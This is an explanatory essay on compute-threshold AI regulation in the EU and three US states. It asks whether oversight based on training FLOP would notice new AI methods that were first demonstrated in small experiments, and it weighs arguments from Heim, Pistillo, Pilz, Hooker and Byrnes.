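# Can compute-based oversight catch AI breakthroughs first shown at small scale?

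## What compute thresholds count

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in a law or regulation, above which an AI model or its developer faces extra duties or a ban. The European Union and three US states have adopted such thresholds to cover the most capable models without burdening the many smaller ones.

Researchers often worked out the methods used in leading AI models years earlier, on far less hardware. A *paradigm shift* is a new method that changes how developers build leading AI systems, rather than a small improvement on the existing method. Its *first demonstration* is the first experiment to show the method working, usually the one in the original paper. The *scale-up* is the later use of the method in a much larger training run. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, was first demonstrated on a handful of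 chips in 2017, and the big training runs came later. Whether compute-based oversight could catch the next shift of that size depends on what the thresholds count and what "catch" means.

### Operations, and operations per second

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A count of FLOP measures the total computing a task used, while hardware capacity is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) the available chips can perform. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, capacity is something like the car's speed. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at full speed, reaches 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. A cluster a hundred times slower can reach the same total in a little over three years.

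Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it, and accept any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 at half of peak speed gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The second uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large transformers, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trained on). A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

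Developers plan all of those inputs before a run starts, so regulators can ask for an estimate in advance and check it afterwards, which is much of the appeal. Pistillo and colleagues add that training compute is an objective number, that nobody can train a model without it, and that large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Training compute also tracks performance, but only loosely for the real-world tasks that matter most. As compute grows, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, while its ability to do a particular task can jump. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look, and they want a way to update it.

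Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that in practice the EU and US regimes relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

### The thresholds on the books

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order also set a separate threshold for hardware capacity, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with a fast internal network. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so neither threshold is in force today.

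The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

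California went next with SB 53, the successor to a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a retreat from direct mandates towards disclosure. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became the template for New York and Illinois. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of its definitions word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces to both the California and New York laws.

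| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Revenue test | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Over $500 million a year for the "large" tier | January 2026 |
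| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | The same | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Disclosure of safety practices and incident reports. Large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same | January 2027 |

The revenue test means that the heavier duties no longer depend on computing. New York's law originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a company qualified once it had spent over $5 million on computing for any one frontier model and over $100 million on all of them together. The amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this spending test with the revenue test. A laboratory with rich investors and no product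 yet could therefore train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still owe only the lighter duties.

California's legislators seem to have anticipated some of this. In their findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy, they warn that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

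### Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data

Before a large training run, developers try out ideas on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, and use existing models to write training data for the new model (synthetic data). This work can be a large part of the total cost. The EU specifies in detail whether the compute used for this work counts towards the threshold, while the US states mostly leave the question open.

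Under the European Commission's general rule, a developer should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data that is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing for all 100. Computing used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download does not count, since a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

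Developers may exclude from the count any computing that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission gives two examples, exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. Developers may also exclude safety testing, the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers, and the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

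The exclusion for lessons learnt covers the first demonstration of a new method. Suppose a team tries a new training method on small models for a year, finds that it works, and then uses it in one large run. The developer counts the large run but none of the earlier experiments, including the one that first showed the method worked. The Commission does not explicitly list abandoned training runs, but the same principle would exclude them unless the developer carried the partly trained parameters over into the final model.

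Other parts of the EU rules are also clearly intended to leave out small-scale research. The Commission dates the start of a model's life from its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds general ability, and notes that smaller experimental runs may come before it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Its reference models below that threshold had been trained purely for research by academic groups and research non-profits. The Commission decided they were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, and changed the figure it had first proposed. The Commission's positions are guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

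The American statutes define the total more briefly. In California and New York it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Neither definition mentions experiments, abandoned runs or synthetic data. Because the total "shall include" the listed items, a regulator might argue that it also includes private synthetic data. That argument would be much harder to make for an experiment on a different, smaller model, because each total covers only one model. The New York State Senate's text also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

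So most *research compute* stays outside the count. The term covers computing spent on experiments, test runs, data generation and unreleased models, and not on the final training of a released model; the EU total picks up the private data generation and little else. *Inference compute*, the computing used to run a trained model, stays outside as well. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none attached any obligation to it. (Generating synthetic data is technically inference, so the EU does count that one use.)

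How much computing this leaves out is uncertain. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training released models, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, in-house use, experiments and synthetic data. They also cite a model by the research group Epoch AI that put the training share at 90% for 2024, so both figures warrant caution.

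### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning's paper mainly forecasts how many models will exceed the thresholds. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. They projected that the world's AI computing would grow roughly 4.1-fold a year, allocated a share of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

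The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For the three states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. Each year adds more models than the year before. When the method was applied retrospectively to 2020 to 2023, its ranges contained every observed count, but this was a fairly easy test because the method's data came from those same years.

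The number regulators have to deal with could be higher or lower than these counts of models. Some of the models will be available only in China, and some will generate images or video and may not qualify as general-purpose. But companies that modify someone else's model may themselves come under the EU rules. The database behind the forecast also lists only notable models, which lowers the median.

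Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. If the law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A fixed threshold falls further below the frontier over time. The same forecast puts about three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a thousand times the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more trained models each year, but the rules on experiments stay the same. A first demonstration is no more visible in 2028 than in 2025 unless the experiment itself is big enough to cross the threshold.

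### What "catching" a breakthrough can mean

Someone who asks whether oversight would have caught the transformer may have any of three things in mind.

One way for a regulator to catch a breakthrough is to learn that a new method exists and works while it is still a small experiment. Current compute thresholds are not designed to do this.

Compute thresholds can alert a regulator when a developer scales up a breakthrough, provided the training run is large enough, but they give the regulator limited information. An EU notification must contain the estimated FLOP and an explanation of how the developer estimated it. New York's disclosure statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The developer doesn't have to explain in either document what is new about the model. The EU's AI Office can request the model's technical documentation, but doesn't receive it automatically.

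The last is noticing either event early enough to act. This depends on *lead time*, the time between when regulators notice a method and when it yields a dangerous capability. The EU expects developers to estimate their total compute before the large run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will cross the threshold, so the Commission could have the whole training run in which to act. California's transparency report is due only when the developer releases the model to others. Large developers there must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and these could arrive before the transparency report.

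Much of the disagreement about compute thresholds comes from people meaning different things by "catching" a breakthrough. Some think it is enough to monitor large training runs, because they mostly want to notice when a method is scaled up and expect to have time to respond. Others expect that it may be too late by then and would restrict small-scale research, some of them through treaties with much lower thresholds. Critics of training compute as a measure doubt that a dangerous method will need a large training run at all. Those who want oversight of the whole developer hope to learn of a new method while it is still inside the company, regardless of how much compute it took to find.

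## The view that watching large training runs is enough

The main defenders of compute thresholds propose them as a way to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), and in a longer version written with Leonie Koessler the same year, Heim treats the threshold as an "initial filter". Regulators need a filter that is quick and cheap to apply, ideally before a model is trained. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, and the results help determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop the extra precautions. Heim compares this to the rules that sort vehicles and drones by weight, which are crude but give regulators somewhere to start.

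Pistillo and colleagues take much the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Neither they nor Heim thinks thresholds are sufficient for governing AI, and they all want capability tests and other rules as well. Their argument supports the narrower claim that oversight of a new kind of AI can begin with the large training run, without covering the small experiments that came before it.

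### Why training compute

Heim and Koessler rest their case on six features of training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give nearly the same list:

- Training compute roughly tracks risk, since a more capable model can do more harm.
- Developers can calculate it cheaply, as a single number. Data quality, by contrast, has many dimensions and no standard measure.
- Cutting it usually makes the model worse. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its abilities, but it can't simply skip the computing and keep them.
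- Because developers can estimate it in advance, they can tighten security before there is a model to steal.
- Outsiders could check it without seeing the model itself, since cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, though the regimes that Ansari examined still rely on developers' own figures.
- It rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly affects rich developers.

They also gave preliminary ratings to alternatives that regulators might use. In the table below, effective compute is the amount of compute older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

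| Possible trigger | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium | Yes |

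The low rating for architecture and training algorithm matters most for new methods. Heim and Koessler argue that both affect a model's capabilities much less than compute does and are hard to quantify, partly because they often improve in sudden steps. This seems a fair reason not to sort ordinary models by their design, but it is less convincing for a paradigm shift, which is almost by definition a sudden step.

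### From a small experiment to a dangerous model

On this view, regulators can ignore small experiments, including the many that lead nowhere. If a team uses a few chips to show that a new method works, the argument goes, the resulting model may beat others of its size, but it was trained with too little compute to do anything very dangerous. To get a dangerous model, someone has to use the method in a much larger run. That run crosses the threshold, so the regulator learns of it and can examine the model.

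The claim that small models aren't dangerous needs the most support. Pistillo and colleagues point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its early, smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, just as people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes. If they are right, a small model can lack an ability that a larger model built the same way will have. A regulator who inspected the small model would then learn little about the danger, which is another reason to wait for the large run.

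This view is really about general-purpose models, and watching large training runs works much less well for specialised ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's executive order had a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but Heim and Koessler doubt that this approach works. Biological tools need around a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many developers.

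Another difficulty is that developers can improve a model after the main training run with little additional compute. Heim estimates that better prompting, fine-tuning and access to tools can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model that was well below the threshold can therefore perform like one above it. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling, and Heim at first recommended counting only pre-training compute.

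That recommendation looks weaker now that developers spend heavily on training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* warns that counting this training could make total training compute a progressively worse guide to capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Still, Ansari, whose proposals concern inference compute, considers training thresholds a useful first screen.

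Developers might also try to hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Heim thinks this would be hard to do unnoticed. A new generation of models typically takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is set just above the compute used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers, each with enough spare capacity.

### Why the largest developers gain first

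Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a capability that needs a huge run today may need a small one later. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, host Rob Wiblin worried that a home computer might soon be able to train models that once required a supercomputer. Tracking large clusters would then be of little use.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that costs will keep falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Chips had come to provide more computing per dollar, and algorithms needed less computing. Pilz and colleagues combine the two effects in the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)), where p is the trained model's performance, i is the money invested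 in training, f_h converts money into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time.

An improvement in either has two effects. More developers can reach a given performance because it takes less money (the *access effect*), and developers who spend the same amount as before get a better model (the *performance effect*). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe earlier described both effects for data efficiency in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Wiblin worries about the access effect. Pilz and colleagues argue that the performance effect usually keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

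Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for any given performance tenfold. Its *compute-equivalent gain* is ten, meaning that the old method would need ten times as much compute to match it. If one developer can do a training run of 10^26 FLOP and another can do one of 10^24, the new method gives them models that would previously have taken 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP respectively. The large developer can now build something that nobody has built before, while the small developer is still well short of what the large one could do even with the old method.

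Suppose some dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method, which neither developer can afford. The new method cuts the requirement to 5 × 10^25. The large developer can afford that immediately, but the small one is still short by a factor of fifty. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the small developer needs a little over four years to close the gap. It needs about three if its budget stays flat and computing per dollar also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips.

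In this example, the capability first appears in a run well above the EU's threshold. When the small developer later reaches the same capability, its run uses only a few times 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold in the EU and in all three US states. So regulators who watch large runs would notice the first dangerous model but miss the ones trained with less compute a few years later.

The large developer would still be ahead even if the small developer had discovered the method and kept it secret. The small developer would have the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP, and the large developer, still using the old method, would have 10^26. To pull ahead, the small developer would need a secret gain of more than a hundredfold. Pilz and colleagues think secrecy is more likely to help the large developers, who can hire many of the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish what they find.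 If a method's gain also grows with the size of the run, the large developers' lead is even bigger.

Heim and Huang made the same argument in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* about DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that drew attention in January 2025 for how little compute it had taken to train. They wrote that the same savings would probably let other companies build more powerful models on larger clusters. They also doubted that DeepSeek was much of an underdog, because it had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and, they thought, had probably needed that much hardware to find its savings by trial and error.

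The evidence for this is fairly thin. Pilz and colleagues give GPT-4 as their example of a large run that came first, since it was the first to pass 10^25 FLOP and showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. Their curves are conceptual and don't estimate how large the lead is or how long it lasts. The basic model also assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, spends a constant amount, and can use only the models it trains itself. When Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions, the leading developers' rising budgets and secret methods widen the lead, while published or stolen models let others skip the training.

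### Whether large runs come first, and soon enough

The view holds only if dangerous capabilities appear in large training runs before they appear in small ones, and if the large runs come early enough to leave time to act.

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the threshold stays harmless. Pilz and colleagues expect the second condition to fail in time, as the access effect spreads each capability to more developers. Their argument therefore requires only that the first dangerous model come from a large run. Even that run could go unnoticed if a developer spread it over many small, unmonitored clusters. Its total FLOP would still exceed the threshold, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer to report it.

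Heim says the frontier shows "what's about to come down the pipe." Pilz and colleagues describe a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. In that time, governments could require developers to share what they know, have defensive tools built with the more advanced models, or restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

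The critical period can also be much shorter than the three or four years in the example. If the large developer publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, the small developer gets the capability at once. The large developer may also fail to notice the capability because it didn't test for it, in which case no one makes use of the critical period. In some fields, especially biology, a better model may not help much in defending against a worse one.

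People who hold this view admit most of this. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Heim and Huang say that capabilities will inevitably spread and that chip controls only delay this. Pilz and colleagues go furthest, writing in their conclusion that compute oversight and defensive tools might both be inadequate if a capability let individuals do enormous harm, or if models of a certain performance were inherently uncontrollable. Governments might then need moratoria on specific areas of research, which is close to what advocates of restricting small-scale research propose.

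### Updating the threshold

Everyone on this side agrees that regulators will have to change the thresholds over time, though the direction isn't obvious. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, a threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest a threshold should need to fall, since a lower threshold covers more small companies and academics, and society may meanwhile get better at coping with models of a given capability. Regulators may also learn that some large models are safe, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. While the US executive order was in force, Heim and Koessler wanted its threshold reviewed at least every couple of months.

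Legislatures rarely move that fast. Pistillo and colleagues warn that outdated definitions have made earlier technology rules useless or counterproductive. They suggest that the US Congress let an agency change the threshold before taking public comments.

A paradigm shift makes the threshold harder to update, because the nine-month figure is an average and improvements tend to come in jumps. If a new method cut the necessary compute tenfold all at once, the threshold would be ten times too high for the capability it was meant to cover. To correct it in time, a regulator would have to know that the method existed and roughly how much compute it saved, and a FLOP count shows neither. Pilz and colleagues do want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to share information, but this would help here only if developers told the regulator about their methods as well as their models.

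## The view that training compute is the wrong thing to watch

Some critics think training compute is a poor guide to danger, so they doubt that regulators could fix compute thresholds by updating them. Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so regulators need better measures. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a small team to build superhuman AI on a few chips, with a method quite unlike today's language models. Hooker is mostly writing about models that already exist and Byrnes about a kind of AI nobody has built, so the evidence for and against their claims is very different.

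### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models, when she wrote the essay. She points out that neither the EU nor the US government explained why it chose its threshold (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively). Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these harms already show up in models far below either threshold.

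Her main evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the best daily score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

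These comparisons are weaker than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. But later figures based on compute itself support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with the standard estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. At MIRI's rates, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after seven to ten months. However, the estimate is sensitive to its starting points. If the first developer to reach a capability used compute wastefully, later developers will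 seem to have made enormous progress.

Hooker attributes the trend partly to better data. Developers who remove duplicates and unhelpful examples can get the same performance from a smaller model or less text, which reduces the FLOP count. She also credits what she calls optimisation, which includes training small models on the outputs of larger ones and making improvements after the main training run that need little compute, such as fine-tuning and access to tools.

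Hooker's argument about architecture is the most relevant to paradigm shifts. A new design can change how much performance a given amount of compute produces, which she thinks could make any existing threshold irrelevant. For example, she doubts that any forecast based on the methods used before deep neural networks would have held after 2012, when a newer network design transformed image recognition.

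Hooker expects another change of this kind. Today's networks learn by minimising their average error, and they see every training example about equally often. They pick up common patterns quickly but need far more compute to learn rare ones. As a result, much of the benefit of a larger model goes to a small part of the data. Networks also tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones. Hooker infers that the next big gain in efficiency will require an entirely different architecture. These weaknesses suggest a lot of room for improvement, but we can't infer from them when someone will find the better design or how much compute the first demonstration will take.

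### Whether the large model still came first

One of Hooker's examples is a network that Google researchers trained in 2012 to recognise cats, using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, by her account, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs, the graphics chips that researchers had begun to use for AI.

Much of that reduction came from hardware. GPUs are far better than ordinary processors at the multiplications that neural networks require, so a few of them could replace thousands of cores. But the number of operations is the same on any chip, as Hooker herself says when she explains the appeal of FLOP. The example doesn't show that training compute fell by anything like that ratio, so it is a better argument against counting machines than against counting operations.

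The order of events also favours the defenders of thresholds, because the large system came before the one that used less compute. Most of Hooker's evidence follows this order, which fits the pattern Pilz and colleagues describe, where the biggest spenders usually get a new capability first. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer, argues against critics of thresholds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

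That pattern has become less consistent. Transformer later reported that OpenAI released GPT-5 with less pre-training than its predecessor, at a time when companies also needed computing power for experiments and for running their models. Hooker has since extended her argument in *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that her essay appeared just as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to GPU infrastructure, so those companies evidently still expected scale to pay off.

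### Predicting what appears at which scale

To choose a threshold well, regulators would need to know roughly what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. Hooker thinks researchers have been poor at predicting this. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have held up only for a model's error in predicting text, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some skills have improved predictably, including writing code (across ten orders of magnitude of compute), but others improve erratically. Regulators want to predict particular dangers several generations ahead, where the formulas are least accurate.

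Pistillo and colleagues use similar evidence to argue for waiting until the large run, but Hooker concludes that nobody knows where to put the threshold. The kind of filter Heim proposes can still work if it flags some harmless models, but it fails if a dangerous model stays below the threshold and regulators never examine it. Unpredictability would also make small experiments hard to assess, since inspectors would have to guess what each method might do at a much larger scale.

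Hooker also describes ways to get around a FLOP count. A company can combine several models, each below the threshold, into one product. While the US order was in force, a developer could avoid its lower threshold for biology by keeping biological data below half of the training data. The European Commission later addressed some of her questions about what to count in its guidelines, but not the broader complaint that a regulator can't tell from a FLOP total how the finished system behaves.

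Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He considered the Biden administration's threshold a plausible first attempt at getting a few leading companies to talk to the government, but thought it would probably be ineffective in any rule that imposed real costs.

### Whether better indicators would notice a small experiment

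Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would rank the models released each year and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Regulators would have a fairly predictable number of models to examine, which would help new AI safety institutes build their skills. They could also rank general-purpose and biological models separately.

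If regulators ranked models by compute, a threshold that rose as developers trained larger models would do almost nothing to reveal a small-scale breakthrough. The model that first demonstrated a new method would be near the bottom of the list. It might not be on the list at all, because researchers often describe an experimental model in a paper, or keep it to themselves, without releasing it. Separate rankings for each field would help a little in fields where even the best models are small.

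However, Hooker proposes ranking models by an index that combines several measures, rather than by compute alone. The index could include tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a general measure, such as how people rate a model's answers. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, suggests using such measures either instead of compute thresholds or alongside them.

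An index could catch some models that a FLOP count misses. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would score highly on a relevant test, however little compute it took to train. The first demonstration of a breakthrough is harder to catch because it may not be impressive in absolute terms. The original transformer, for example, translated sentences and would have failed any test of dangerous scientific knowledge.

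Regulators might do better by looking for models that perform surprisingly well for their training compute. Hooker doesn't propose this, although her index could contain the numbers they would need. Someone would still have to test small research models and report the results. Regulators would also flag many projects that turn out not to matter, because small models often do surprisingly well for ordinary reasons, such as learning from a larger model's outputs. Hooker's own evidence includes many examples.

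### Superhuman AI on a few chips

Byrnes has a more radical objection. He doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field, though he doesn't argue for this belief in the essay. He thinks companies are using enormous amounts of computing and engineering to make up for having the wrong kind of algorithm. He expects someone to find a fairly simple learning method that works more like the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years.

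The brain is Byrnes's main evidence that such a method exists. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one general learning algorithm. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works but don't agree on one, so Byrnes concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm left to discover.

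He also expects the next paradigm to need very little compute. The relationship between compute and performance can differ between methods, so he sees no reason for the next paradigm to follow the curves for language models. He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate would be around 2 × 10^22. The EU's threshold is 500 times that, and the three US states' threshold is 5,000 times that. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half of peak speed, could do that much computation in about seven weeks.

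This estimate rests largely on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. But it could be much too low and the thresholds would still be too high. A commenter on the essay estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure but still only about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. That much computing would have cost about $200,000 in 2025.

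Byrnes expects the final steps to be quick as well. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. He compares the future method to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A system that learns this way starts from scratch, so researchers might have to get most of the method right before it could do anything that language models can't. Byrnes guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

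Byrnes thinks the work would look like an obscure branch of AI with a few niche uses until shortly before it produced superintelligence. The whole change from apparent irrelevance would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run. He doesn't expect developers to release the system before then, or even to use it much themselves. Regulators who waited for impressive results would have almost no lead time. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train their own systems. He therefore thinks it would help governments only marginally to know where all the giant data centres are and what they are running.

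### Why nobody has found it yet

An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a method already. AI companies spend billions of dollars on research, and a method that did far more with far less computing would be extremely valuable. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for expecting more gradual progress.

He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier. But it does happen, and his examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are less convincing as a comparison with AI,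 where a large industry is looking for better methods.

His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

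The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports Byrnes, since it shows that mathematicians had missed a proof for 167 years. But he also suggested that an answer can be hard to find and still be elegant in hindsight. This proof is not elegant, although someone may yet find a shorter one.

The proof also makes it harder to accept Byrnes's reply to people who expect language models to discover the next paradigm themselves. He predicted that the models would only be useful research tools, like Google or a programming library, which now seems too modest. If AI systems at large companies do find the new method, its first demonstration might happen at a developer that regulators already watch, even if the experiment is tiny. Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

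### Whether the first version would need a large run

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised what he thinks is a much better objection than the one Byrnes answered. He argued that people will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine that version with language models, or make up for its inefficiency with a huge amount of computing. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

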